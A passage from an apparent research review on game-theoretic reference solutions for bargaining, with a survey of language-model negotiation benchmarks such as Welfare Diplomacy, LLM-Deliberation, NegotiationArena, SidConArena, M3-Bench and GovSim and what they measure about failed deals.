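In the car sale described earlier, half the buyers have a limit of 5,500 and half a limit of 8,000. To turn this into a test, a designer has to list the possible **types** of buyer, meaning versions that differ in their private facts, and say how likely each is. She also has to work out how the seller's beliefs should change during the haggling. Suppose the seller asks for 7,000. Every buyer with the lower limit refuses, and so do 40 per cent of those with the higher limit, who hope for a better price. Out of 100 buyers, 70 refuse, and 20 of those have the higher limit. After a refusal, the seller should put the chance of a higher limit at 20/70, or about 29 per cent.

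The designer also needs a reference solution, an account of how competent players would behave. Without one, she cannot tell a breakdown caused by bad play from one that good players could not have avoided. The usual reference for games with hidden information is a **perfect Bayesian equilibrium**, which consists of a strategy for each player and a set of beliefs for every point at which a player has to act. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use a definition by the economist Giacomo Bonanno, which has three conditions:

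- At every decision point, each player's strategy must be its best option, given its beliefs and the other players' strategies.
- Wherever play could lead, beliefs must follow Bayes' rule. If r(h) is the probability that play reaches history h, a player's belief in h is r(h) divided by the sum of r over all the histories it cannot tell apart. In the car sale this is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), the same 29 per cent.
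- Beliefs must also make sense after a move that the strategies rule out, where Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. Bonanno requires one ranking of all histories by plausibility, and a player may believe only in the most plausible histories that fit what it has seen.

### A trade that should sometimes fail

The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple example in 1983. A buyer's value v and a seller's cost c each lie between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely, and each side knows only its own. Both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade halfway between the two prices, and otherwise they don't trade.

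Honesty is a poor strategy here. Suppose the seller always asked for exactly its cost. A buyer with a value of 0.6 who bid 0.6 would trade 60 per cent of the time at an average price of 0.45, for an average gain of 0.09. If the buyer bid 0.4 instead, it would trade only 40 per cent of the time but at an average price of 0.3, for an average gain of 0.12. Sellers have the same reason to ask for too much. The two exaggerations are best replies to each other when

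bid = (2/3)v + 1/12 and ask = (2/3)c + 1/4.

The buyer's half can be checked from these asks, which are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. A bid of b succeeds with probability (3/2)(b − 1/4), and the average price when it does is (3/4)b + 1/16. The buyer maximises (b − 1/4)(v − (3/4)b − 1/16), and setting the derivative to zero gives b = (2/3)v + 1/12. The seller's calculation mirrors this one. Economists call this pair of strategies the linear equilibrium. Neither side sees anything about the other before it acts, so each side's beliefs are the starting odds.

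The bid reaches the ask only when the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 would bid 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 would ask 0.52, so they would lose a trade worth a combined 0.2.

If v and c are the axes of a unit square, the worthwhile trades fill half of it. The trades that happen fill a triangle with two sides of 3/4 and an area of 9/32, so 9/16 of worthwhile trades go through and 7/16 fail. The share of surplus lost is smaller because the trades that fail are the less valuable ones. The gap g between value and cost has density 1 − g, so the possible surplus is the integral of g(1 − g) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Starting the integral at 1/4, the smallest gap at which trade happens, gives 9/64, or about 84 per cent of the possible total.

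Better rules cannot prevent all the lost trades. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and seller whose value and cost are private and independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. They proved that no set of trading rules has an equilibrium in which the two trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, neither expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider contributes money.

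An outsider could solve the problem by subsidizing trades. The buyer would pay the seller's stated cost, and the seller would receive the buyer's stated value. Neither could get a better price by lying, so both might as well be honest. But the outsider would have to cover the difference on every trade. In the uniform example this subsidy averages 1/6, equal to the average surplus from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that, without a subsidy, no rules for this example can produce a higher average surplus than the linear equilibrium's 9/64.

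Zero breakdown is therefore the wrong target for a test of this kind. Two agents may be playing as well as the situation allows even if they fail to complete 44 per cent of worthwhile trades. A pair that never fails is probably honest and easy to exploit. If both sides are honest, each gains 1/12 on average. If the buyer then learns to bid two-thirds of its value while the seller stays honest, the buyer's average gain rises to 1/9 and the seller's more than halves, to 1/27. Together they still realise 89 per cent of the surplus, so a benchmark that counted only surplus would rank this lopsided pair above the pair in equilibrium.

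The designer also has to choose among equilibria. In one, the two sides trade at a price of 1/2 or not at all, which realises gains of 1/8 out of a possible 1/6. In another, every buyer bids 0, every seller asks 1 and nobody trades.

### What a lock adds to a game

Commitment needs a binding move, a way for the other side to verify it, and rules about timing. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets out these requirements for persuasion, where one party knows something that matters to another. For example, a school that grades students for employers has to choose its grading policy before it sees any work, tell employers truthfully what the policy is, and then grade as it said it would. If it does none of this, its grades are cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody. A simulator can guarantee all three steps by carrying them out in order, whereas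 a real school needs a reputation or a law to hold it to them.

In bargaining, both sides may be able to commit. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. If verifying a lock takes time, both may lock before either sees what the other has done.

Suppose the resource is worth 100. If one system locks in a demand for 60, the other settles for the remaining 40. If neither does, they split the resource evenly. If both do, their demands add up to 120 and they get nothing.

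| | Column never locks | Column locks |
|---|---|---|
| **Row never locks** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Row locks** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken. In the equilibrium that treats the two alike, each locks one time in five, so both lock one time in 25.

The table applies when neither system can see the other's lock in time. To see the effect of a shorter delay, suppose each system gets one chance to lock, at a random moment in the same hour. A system that follows the locking rule locks unless it has already seen the other's lock. If verification takes a fraction d of the hour, two such systems both lock if their moments fall less than d apart, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − d)². Otherwise the earlier one gets 60 and the later one 40, so each averages 50(1 − d)².

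Whether to follow the locking rule depends on the delay. Against a system that never locks, following the rule earns 60, compared with 50 for never locking. Against a system that also follows the rule, following it earns 50(1 − d)², which is more than the 40 from never locking only if the delay is shorter than about six minutes and twenty seconds.

| Delay | Both lock, if both follow the rule | Average for each | Kind of game | Both lock, in equilibrium |
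|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50 | Race to be first | 0% |
| 6 minutes | 19% | 40.5 | Social dilemma | 19% |
| 15 minutes | 44% | 28.1 | Chicken | 9% |
| 30 minutes | 75% | 12.5 | Chicken | 5% |
| 60 minutes | 100% | 0 | Chicken | 4% |

With a six-minute delay, each system does better by locking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither locked, which is a social dilemma. At 15 minutes, the best reply to a system that locks is to give way, so the systems face a bargaining problem over which one gives way. The last column shows the result in the equilibrium where both systems use the same strategy to choose between the two policies. Clashes are most common just below the threshold, because longer delays make sensible systems cautious. Systems that ignored the danger would clash more often as the delay grew.

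The model is crude, since a smarter system might lock only early in the hour, when the other is less likely to have already locked without its knowledge. But it shows that changing one number in the code can turn a bargaining environment into another social dilemma, so the designer has to check which one she has built.

### What recent builders had to do

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) started with a published solution but still had to extend it. Their game has a seller who makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer who resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand is high (averaging 80 units) or low (averaging 40), while the seller thinks the two equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Each side has a discount factor for delay. At 0.4, a deal is worth only 40 per cent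 as much if it comes a round later.

The published solution, by Feng and colleagues in 2015, covers only negotiations that the seller opens. The buyer makes the opening offer in half of Liang and Xu's 16 conditions, so they had to derive an equilibrium for those. They proved that one exists but did not claim that it is unique.

The main complication is that a buyer with high demand may pretend to have low demand. Suppose the buyer's discount factor is 0.4 and the seller's is 0.9. According to Liang and Xu's formulas, a high-demand buyer earns about 338 by making its own offer, but would earn about 390 by copying the offer a low-demand buyer would naturally make, 40 units for about 2,010. The seller would know this and distrust that offer. A buyer that really has low demand therefore orders about 38 units for about 1,959, an offer the high-demand buyer gains nothing by copying. When both discount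 factors are 0.9, pretending is not profitable and the low-demand buyer can order 40. When the seller opens the negotiation, the solution has more cases, which depend on the buyer's patience and the seller's starting beliefs, and Liang and Xu had to compute the boundaries numerically.

They then ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself.

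| | Language models | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Rounds to reach a deal | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible surplus, counting delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

A deal in three rounds would look quick without the reference. The reference also shows that full agreement is the right target in this game, unlike in the uniform example, because a deal is worthwhile whether demand is high or low. However, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the strongest.

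The reference depends on the discount factors, which a company's instructions to its agent would probably not mention. Liang and Xu removed them in another 540 negotiations. Theory allows any division of the surplus when delay does not reduce its value, so they had to compare the results with their own earlier runs rather than with a theoretical prediction. The models took 4.02 rounds on average, up from 3.39, and realised almost the same share of the surplus.

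Letting the models chat created more work. GPT-4o-mini extracted the agreed terms from each conversation, and Liang and Xu had a model from another company check a sample of 300. A wider search found four contracts in which a model had entered the price per unit as the total payment.

Most games have no published solution to extend, so their designers would need a general method. Konicki and colleagues describe theirs as the first efficient way to approximate this kind of equilibrium for two-player games in general. Their algorithm plays a game against itself repeatedly. Each time, it estimates how much better every action would have done given the player's current beliefs, shifts the strategies towards the better actions, and updates the beliefs to match.

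Their proof that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games, so it does not apply to bargaining. They also tested the algorithm on about 2,000 non-zero-sum games derived from a card game. The most a player could gain by changing its action at any one decision point averaged roughly 0.01, when payoffs were around 10. In a version of the item-splitting game where each player also has a private outside offer, they used the algorithm to guide a search for good strategies, but it did not clearly outperform a standard method that ignores beliefs. They suggest that too little information stayed hidden, since each player can reveal whether its outside offer is high or low.

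The algorithm's running time grows with the number of possible histories, and negotiations have many. If a player can make 20 different offers on each of ten turns, there are about ten trillion sequences of offers.

Commitment is easier to solve for if nothing is secret. Benac and colleagues describe an earlier attempt, the Markov Commitment Games that Shuhui Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025. In these games, agents propose joint commitments that restrict their later actions if every agent accepts. Zhu and colleagues tested these games on small payoff tables, mainly to show that a new training method worked.

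Benac and colleagues wanted larger games that would serve as a benchmark. They represent each player's possible commitments as a row of zeros, each of which can become a one but can't change back. Most of their games have ten players, who pursue 15 goals and can agree on up to four actions per turn. In the small version, each player has one or two possible commitments, so there are at most 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. A computer can work backwards from the end of the game through all of these and find exactly how self-interested players would behave. In the large version, each player has five possible commitments, so there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion, which is too many for this calculation.

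For the large games, Benac and colleagues therefore use a weaker reference, the no-negotiation baseline described earlier. They compare three simple methods for judging an unfinished set of deals. The first counts only the payoff so far, the optimistic method assumes that good outcomes will happen anyway, and the threat-based method assumes that others will carry out credible threats. In large games where players' interests often clash and most goals benefit them, the threat-based method scored 54 points more in total than no negotiation, while the optimistic method scored 261 fewer. When most goals were harmful and some deals contained hidden traps, the optimistic method gained 12 points and the threat-based method lost 197.

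The ranking of the methods in the small games largely carried over to the large ones, so the reference that takes less compute seems to be a fair substitute for the exact one. The score is a sum, however, so a settlement can score well even if it leaves some players worse off than they would have been without negotiation. Learning agents trained with two standard methods scored about 45 points below no negotiation, though with large margins of error. A MARL researcher who adopted this benchmark would therefore start without a learning baseline that works.

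The benchmark also leaves out the kind of commitment in the 60 per cent example. In Benac and colleagues' games and in Markov Commitment Games, a commitment binds only after the other party accepts it, so two parties cannot bind themselves to incompatible demands.

### Where the cost lies

Small games with hidden information or commitment are easy to program, which is the obvious objection to this view. The price-naming game needs two random numbers and a comparison, and the lock game needs a clock and a rule about who can see what. Schmid and colleagues built a sale with hidden quality in 2020, and the item-splitting game has had hidden values since 2017.

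Combining hidden values with commitment takes little extra code. A designer could let the buyer in the price-naming game publish a binding maximum before the two sides name their prices. But the maximum would reveal something about the buyer's value, and the buyer would choose it with that in mind. The equilibrium formulas would no longer hold, and somebody would have to solve the game again. Most of the work is therefore in the mathematics, and it grows with each feature that makes the game more interesting.

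A designer can avoid some of this work by accepting a rougher standard of comparison. *Who Should Know What?* draws on a version of the price problem in which value and cost are uniform between 20 and 100, but its agents alternate offers and it doesn't compute an equilibrium. It uses 15 pairs of values and costs for which trade is worthwhile, and scores an even split 1 and a breakdown 0. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, agents with hidden values cannot expect to score 1 every time. But the paper also runs the same pairs with the values revealed, which gives a comparison that requires no theory. With four messages allowed, GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 70 per cent of negotiations when the agents knew only that a worthwhile price existed, and in 93.3 per cent when they knew both values. The difference is a reasonable estimate of how many deals were lost because the numbers were hidden, though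 the deals became much less even.

Lin and colleagues used language models to find the equilibria. They tested several models on problems with known answers, then asked OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which passed, to solve the new persuasion games. This takes little effort, but a model that solves textbook problems may still get a new game wrong, and there would be no known answer to check it against. Researchers could measure regret instead, although regret can give a perfect score to a complete breakdown in bargaining.

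Realism is harder to provide at low cost. In a simulator, a commitment binds because the program enforces it. DiGiovanni imagines real systems making commitments by deploying subagents whose instructions others can audit, but it is unclear how reliable such audits would be. The agenda promotes **safe Pareto improvements**, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies. For example, two parties could agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The existing results assume that each party can check both what the other has committed to and what it would have committed to in other circumstances. A designer can meet this assumption by letting agents read each other's code, but the test then provides little evidence about systems that cannot. Long games played by language models, such as Welfare Diplomacy,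 add the expense of running the models.

The cost explanation is more convincing for benchmarks than for testbeds, because a researcher can produce and study breakdowns without knowing their ideal rate. It is least convincing for the 60 per cent game, which has no hidden values and can be solved by hand. Yet only divide-the-grid, of the eleven environments compared earlier, comes close to offering a lock like the one in that game.

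## What benchmarks for language-model agents show about the four explanations

Since 2023, many researchers have tested cooperation in language models instead of in agents trained from scratch in gridworlds. The change allows a rough test of the four explanations, because it removed some obstacles to building bargaining environments and left others. A text game needs no map and no training run. A designer writes instructions for each side, a program that reads the offers and a rule for scoring them, and the models can already haggle. Few of these games use any of Melting Pot's code. Still, choosing a welfare function or a fair set of partners is as hard in text as in a gridworld.

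### What each explanation predicts

If bargaining environments were scarce because they took too much work to build, or because researchers inherited other games from DeepMind, bargaining tests should have multiplied once text made them easy to write. If they stayed rare, that would be evidence against both explanations. If the cause was the lack of an agreed measure, researchers might still build the tests, but they would tend to report a convenient number such as profit rather than how often different agents fail to agree.

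| Explanation | Prediction for language-model benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Cost of construction | Bargaining tests multiply, except for designs that need new mathematics |
| Inheritance from DeepMind | Bargaining tests multiply and take their games from elsewhere |
| No agreed measure | Bargaining tests multiply but do not report breakdowns between different agents |
| Many equilibria | Bargaining tests multiply but mostly pair a model with its own copies, or produce rankings that depend on the partners |

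The cost and inheritance explanations predict the same growth in benchmarks, so counting new benchmarks cannot show which is right. The predictions also somewhat favor all four explanations, because most of the benchmarks came out before anyone wrote the predictions down. The details of what the benchmarks measure are therefore better evidence than how many there are.

### Welfare Diplomacy

In 2023, Mukobi and colleagues complained that most benchmarks are zero-sum or purely cooperative, and as a remedy they proposed a version of the board game Diplomacy with a different aim. In the standard game, seven players capture supply centres, the provinces that support armies and fleets, and the first to hold 18 wins. One player's gain is always a loss for others, so the players have nothing to gain from a general peace.

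Welfare Diplomacy changes three rules of Diplomacy. Each winter, a country earns welfare points equal to its number of centres minus its number of units. The game ends after a fixed number of years. Each country tries to collect as many points as possible, and there is no single winner. A country with six centres and six armies earns nothing that year, but if it disbands four armies it earns four points. If all seven countries disarm, they all collect points every year, but a country with few armies is easy to invade, and captured centres are worth points too.

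Mukobi and colleagues argued that a benchmark for cooperation should meet three criteria:

- **Everyone can gain by cooperating.** Some equilibria should be better for all players than others, and reaching them should take real skill.
- **Skilled play helps the whole group.** The best equilibria should involve little betrayal and few alliances at other players' expense.
- **The game contains bargaining problems.** These test whether players can negotiate a compromise and how well they cope when they cannot.

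Standard Diplomacy fails all three. Any change in the outcome that helps one player harms another, so the seven players cannot fall back to an outcome that is worse for all of them, although smaller groups can.

Mukobi and colleagues proved that a bargaining problem exists, but only for a simplified board. On that board, each player's home centre is next to a neutral centre, and two of the players are next to the same neutral centre. The players can take the neutral centres and then disarm, ready to punish anyone who rearms. This plan has two versions, depending on which of the two players gets the shared centre, and each prefers the version that gives it the centre. Mukobi and colleagues conjecture that similar disputes arise on the real map among Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy over Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece.

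The two main measures were Nash welfare and exploitability. Nash welfare multiplies the seven players' average points per year and takes the seventh root to return the result to the original scale. If six players average 4 points and the seventh averages 1, Nash welfare is about 3.3, compared with an ordinary average of about 3.6. If the seventh gets nothing, Nash welfare is zero. Exploitability is how much one or two players gain by switching to a strategy designed to take advantage of the rest.

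The exploiter first plays the same peaceful game as GPT-4. Once the other players have ten or fewer units, or three years have passed, it switches to a policy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning for the standard game, and conquers its neighbours. Once it has taken more than ten centres, or only two years remain, it switches back to GPT-4, disbands its armies and collects points.

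GPT-4 had the highest Nash welfare of the six models, and Claude 2.0 also did better than a player choosing moves at random. Many of the other agents did no better than random. Most of the agents disarmed but did not defend themselves, and a single exploiter could take advantage of them. Mukobi and colleagues describe them as "extremely dovish and credulous" because they kept attributing peaceful motives to players that had already attacked.

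These results provide little evidence about bargaining failure. Except for the exploiters, the same model played all seven countries, so agents with different ideas of a fair division never played each other. Low Nash welfare could result from unskilled play, mutual fear or a dispute over who gets a territory such as Bulgaria. A separate proficiency score helps to identify unskilled play, but no score measures how often players disagree over territory. The upper limit on Nash welfare comes from a hand-written policy that assumes one particular division of the neutral centres, which is what the players would have to bargain over.

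The game was also expensive to run. Most games used more than three million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so Mukobi and colleagues could run only five games per condition. They ran each set of exploiters only once. They proposed testing models against a variety of other agents as future work.

Little work seems to have built directly on Welfare Diplomacy. *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) and *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) present newer games in which language models have partly conflicting interests. Both cite other work on Diplomacy but not Welfare Diplomacy.

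### Tests that count failed deals

Mukobi and colleagues dismissed existing negotiation tests for language models as simple games between two agents, but one of the papers they cited for this describes a game with six parties. That paper, *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), adapts an exercise from negotiation classes into a test first known as LLM-Deliberation. The parties negotiate over a project such as an airport, with five issues to settle and 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for every option and a secret minimum total score that it needs from a deal.

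A deal passes if at least five of the six parties, including the project's proposer and its funder, get more than their minimum. About 55 deals, or 8 per cent of those possible, would pass. The parties make non-binding offers over 24 turns of discussion, and then the proposer makes a final offer. If it fails, each party gets a fallback value, usually equal to its minimum.

With the most successful prompt, GPT-4 agents ended with a passing deal in 81 per cent of games, and with a deal that satisfied all six parties in 33 per cent. In the 19 per cent of games that ended without a passing deal, the proposer had suggested one earlier. GPT-3.5 agents reached a passing deal in at most 20 per cent of games. They proposed deals below their own minimum at least about a fifth of the time, so many of their failures probably came from bad arithmetic rather than a clash of interests.

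Abdelnabi and colleagues also had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agents negotiate with each other, and the GPT-4 agents scored higher than GPT-3.5 agents in the same roles. In other versions, they told one party to be greedy or to sabotage the talks. The saboteur's fallback is worth more than 100, the highest score any deal can give. A breakdown in that version is not a bargaining failure, because no deal would have been better for everybody.

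*Who Should Know What?* reports agreement rates for its haggling game and also separates finding a good deal from completing it. It takes the value of the best outcome the agents' offers allowed and subtracts the value of the outcome they reached. The difference can be large in its auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same time. The rules match the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair trades only if the bid is at least the asking price.

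When Claude Opus 5.5 agents knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, they realised 94.6 per cent of the possible gains. When they knew every value and cost exactly, the share fell to 64.1 per cent. In both conditions, the matched pairs could have produced over 99 per cent of the possible gains, but with full information the sellers asked for more and the buyers offered less, so many pairs did not trade because the seller's price was above the buyer's. Private information cannot explain these failures. They are closer to Schelling's crossed letters, since each agent commits to a price without seeing the others' and cannot revise it.

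A similar situation arises at the haggling game's deadline. Negotiations are limited to six messages, and the last can only accept or reject, so an offer in the fifth is take-it-or-leave-it. When both sides knew everything, GPT-5.1 agents made a fifth-message offer in 56.7 per cent of negotiations and demanded more than before in about three-quarters of those offers. When they knew only that a worthwhile price existed, they made such an offer in 16.7 per cent.

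The paper also pairs four different models with each other. Exact information lowered the auction scores of all six pairings, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points, so the problem is not limited to copies of one model. But for haggling between different models, the main results give only a score that combines agreement with evenness. Pairings that included GPT-5.1 lost 13 to 28 points when the surplus was large and both sides knew everything, and the score does not show whether they failed to agree or agreed on lopsided deals. Agreement and evenness can move in opposite directions. When copies of Grok 4.7 negotiated with each other, their agreement rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent, while the evenness score of their deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

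Failed deals are hard to count in text because a program has to recognise when two models have agreed. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) first found a large gap in deal rates between free conversation and negotiations that followed a fixed format, but much of it came from agreements their program had missed. After they corrected for this, one model reached a deal in about 97 per cent of free conversations and the other in 93.3 per cent, a difference of one negotiation with 30 trials per condition.

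### Tests that absorb failed deals into a ranking

Other benchmarks let models meet each other but report mainly who did better. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, built NegotiationArena, which has three games for two players:

- **Resource exchange.** One player starts with 25 Xs and 5 Ys and the other with 5 Xs and 25 Ys. Both try to maximise their total.
- **Ultimatum.** The players have up to eight turns to split $100 and get nothing if they fail.
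- **Buying and selling.** The seller's cost is 40 and the buyer would pay up to 60. Each knows only its own figure.

An accepted offer ends the game and binds both sides, and there is no other way for a player to commit. Bianchi and colleagues played four models against each other, with 60 games for each ordered pair. The resource exchange is not really a bargaining problem, because the total is always 60 units and any gain for one player is a loss for the other. (*Who Should Know What?* adapted this game and gave each side private values for X and Y, which makes worthwhile trades possible.)

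Bianchi and colleagues define a win as getting more than the other player, and they leave ties out of the win rate, including negotiations that collapse with nothing exchanged. An agent that gets $70 in seven games out of ten and no deal in the other three therefore has a win rate of 100 per cent and an average of $49. An agent that accepts $49 every time has the same average and a win rate of zero. In a milder case from their experiments, telling GPT-4 to be sly and insulting in the ultimatum game raised its win rate to 82 per cent, but its average payoff stayed at about $49 because more of its negotiations collapsed. The average payoff includes the failures but does not show how many there were.

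Feng and colleagues based SidConArena on Sidereal Confluence, a board game in which players trade resources to run their factories. Each agent has different factories and cannot meet its own needs, so trade creates a surplus. Agents negotiate in free text, and the program carries out a trade once both sides confirm it. The agents then run their factories and bid for new assets. They can see much of each other's resources and assets but not each other's plans or sealed bids.

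Feng and colleagues first gave every seat to copies of one model, then held a 20-game tournament in which different models shared an economy. The first setup produced final scores and the second produced Elo ratings. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, one player's gain is another's loss, so the ratings would not change if better trades doubled everyone's final wealth. The researchers recorded rejected offers and describe plans to measure how often agents made trades that helped both sides, but their main results do not include a rate of failed deals.

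Feng and colleagues give examples of poor trading. In one, GPT-4o-mini traded three units of industry, worth 3, for a ship worth 1. In another, an agent with a scarce token that two others wanted took the first offer at once. Feng and colleagues treat this as lost surplus. But a seller who accepts a low price mostly gives part of the surplus to the buyer, and surplus is lost only if the other buyer needed the token more.

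SidConArena lists what its rules leave out, including non-binding promises, conditional agreements, reputation and betrayal. Agents also cannot lock in a demand before the others respond.

M3-Bench, by Xie and colleagues, covers more kinds of game, with 24 in total. Four are clear bargaining problems: Chicken, the concert game, the ultimatum game, and a negotiation in which two players take turns over five rounds proposing how to split 10 points. All four have full information. The negotiation is easy to solve by working backwards from the final round, and the first player should get nine or ten points immediately. Competent players would therefore always agree, so every breakdown is a mistake.

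M3-Bench also has a game about commitment, but there the commitment solves a social dilemma. Each player puts down a deposit of 2, and a player who breaks the agreement loses it to the other. Without the deposit, a player facing a cooperator gets 5 by cheating and 3 by cooperating. With it, the cheater also gets 3, and the victim gets 2 instead of 0.

The researchers had each model play 50 games against each type of opponent, and logged rejected offers and the value lost through rejection. They then converted everything into scores from 0 to 100. In the alternating-offers game, GPT-5.1 scored 93 and the human participants scored 84 for their behaviour, but these scores don't show how many of their negotiations failed.

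The 2024 Concordia contest, reported by Smith and colleagues, tested submitted agents with partners they had not met. Its scenarios ranged from negotiation to collective action. In one, traders haggle over a price. In another, friends want to spend the evening together but prefer different pubs, which gives it the same structure as the concert game. The scenarios differ in how much agents can hide or commit to. As in the other benchmarks, a ranking by score does not distinguish a lost sale from a sale at a bad price, since both lower the score.

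| Test | Private information | Binding moves | Who plays whom | Failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Deliberation | Scores and minimums | Final deal | Mostly one model in every seat, some mixed games | Agreement rates |
| Welfare Diplomacy | Private messages | None | One model in every seat, plus exploiters | Not separated |
| NegotiationArena | Cost and price limit, in one game | Accepted offers | Every ordered pair of models | In average payoff, not in win rate |
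| Concordia contest | Varies | Varies | Unfamiliar partners | Part of the score |
| M3-Bench | None in the four bargaining games | Accepted offers | Every type of opponent | Logged, then part of the score |
| SidConArena | Plans and sealed bids | Agreed trades and bids | Copies, plus 20 mixed games | Not in main results |
| *Who Should Know What?* | Researchers vary it | Accepted offers, auction prices | Copies, plus pairs of four models | Agreement rates for copies |

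### The same kind of test for a commons

Commons benchmarks for language models can be easier to score than bargaining ones. In GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues released in 2024, five agents fish a lake that can hold 100 tons. Whatever they leave each month doubles, up to that limit, so they can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. The main measure is whether the resource survives for twelve months, and even the best model managed this in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The five agents have the same role, so an equal split is the obvious one and they don't need to bargain over it.

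M3-Bench has a similar game for four players, with a starting stock of 40, a limit of 60 and twelve rounds. The stock S grows by 0.3 × S × (1 − S/60) each round, which is 4 when S is 40. If each player takes 1 per round, the stock stays at 40 and each can take 10 in the last round, for a total of 21 each. If each takes 10 at the start, only 4 units are left for the group, and nobody ends with much more than 11. A researcher can tell which group did better from either the total catch or the time to collapse, without choosing between theories of fairness.

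A designer could turn either game into a bargaining problem by giving the players unequal needs or boats of different sizes. The players would then have to decide who may catch how much, and a healthy lake would no longer be enough to show that they had divided the catch well.

### How the predictions fared

Bargaining tests have multiplied. Besides the seven in the table, *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tests models on the skills needed at different stages of a negotiation. Albayaydh and Zhao describe a "fast-growing" literature and list several more tests, including a 2026 game of 50 to 60 turns that combines auctions, bargaining and bluffing. The balance within test suites has also shifted toward bargaining. M3-Bench has four clear bargaining problems and four textbook social dilemmas, and four other games, about trust, loans, insurance and wages, contain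 a similar temptation to cheat. The ratio of social dilemmas to bargaining problems is therefore between one to one and two to one, depending on whether those last four count, which is well below the upper estimates for Melting Pot.

The growth fits the **cost** explanation fairly well. Many designers also avoided the mathematics by not using an equilibrium as the reference point. Bianchi and colleagues compared the sale price with 50, the midpoint between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit. A careful reference point still takes work, as the supply-chain study and the multi-party benchmark described earlier show, but a designer can publish a useful test without one.

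Cost is a weaker explanation for why binding threats are still missing, because in text a designer can add one with a sentence in the instructions. GT-HarmBench did something similar when it told models that the other side had signed a contract to yield. Of the seven tests in the table, only the auctions in *Who Should Know What?* come close to letting two sides lock in incompatible demands, and they force every agent to do so.

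The move to text also shifted some of the expense from building testbeds to running them. Feng and colleagues put SidConArena's token use at about 0.6 million per agent for each complete game round, and they cite the expense as a reason for running a limited number of games. A gridworld agent takes a lot of computing to train but little for each further game, so a tournament with many partners may cost more in text than in a gridworld.

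**Inheritance.** The new tests borrowed their games from sources such as a teaching exercise, a commercial board game and economics textbooks. They have also started to borrow from one another. *Who Should Know What?* reuses a game from NegotiationArena, and the Stanford researcher James Zou co-wrote both papers. Researchers who start from a negotiation exercise build negotiation tests, just as those who started from Clean Up studied rivers and orchards.

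The Concordia contest complicates this account. Concordia came from DeepMind, and Joel Leibo helped develop both Concordia and Melting Pot. Yet Concordia's environments include haggling and choosing a pub. If DeepMind's preference for social dilemmas had caused the scarcity, its text environments should have been limited to them too. The simplest explanation is that talking and making offers are easy to add to a text game but awkward to add to a gridworld. That is closer to the cost explanation than to inheritance.

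**No agreed measure.** The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Abdelnabi and colleagues made agreement rates their main result in 2023, so researchers could count breakdowns without settling what a fair deal is. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) instead recorded how often models reach an equilibrium that is also Pareto-efficient. By that standard, meeting at either concert counts as a success in Bach or Stravinsky, and the researcher need not choose between them. However, results can depend heavily on the numbers in the payoff table, according to a footnote in the paper.

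Yet tests that mix models rarely report in their main results how often different models fail to agree. NegotiationArena, SidConArena and M3-Bench all pair different agents but fold the failures into wins, ratings or scores. *Who Should Know What?* gives agreement rates when a model bargains with its own copies, but a combined score when it bargains with other models. This is roughly what the scoring explanation predicts. But an agreement rate is no harder to calculate for two different models than for two copies of one, so the lack of a measure cannot be the whole reason. These tests were mainly designed to compare models or information rules, and a single score is convenient for that.

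**Many equilibria.** Self-play is still common, and apart from the exploiters it is the only form of play in Welfare Diplomacy. But several groups tested models against each other despite the difficulty of ranking them. That difficulty did affect the rankings, though. In the resource exchange between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the model that went second won most of the decisive games, 76 per cent for GPT-4 and 72 per cent for Claude 2.1. Bianchi and colleagues tested both orders to account for this. Feng and colleagues found that a model's results with its own copies were related to its rating in mixed games but did not match it, and suggest that some models adapt badly to unfamiliar partners.

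### Other reasons for the growth

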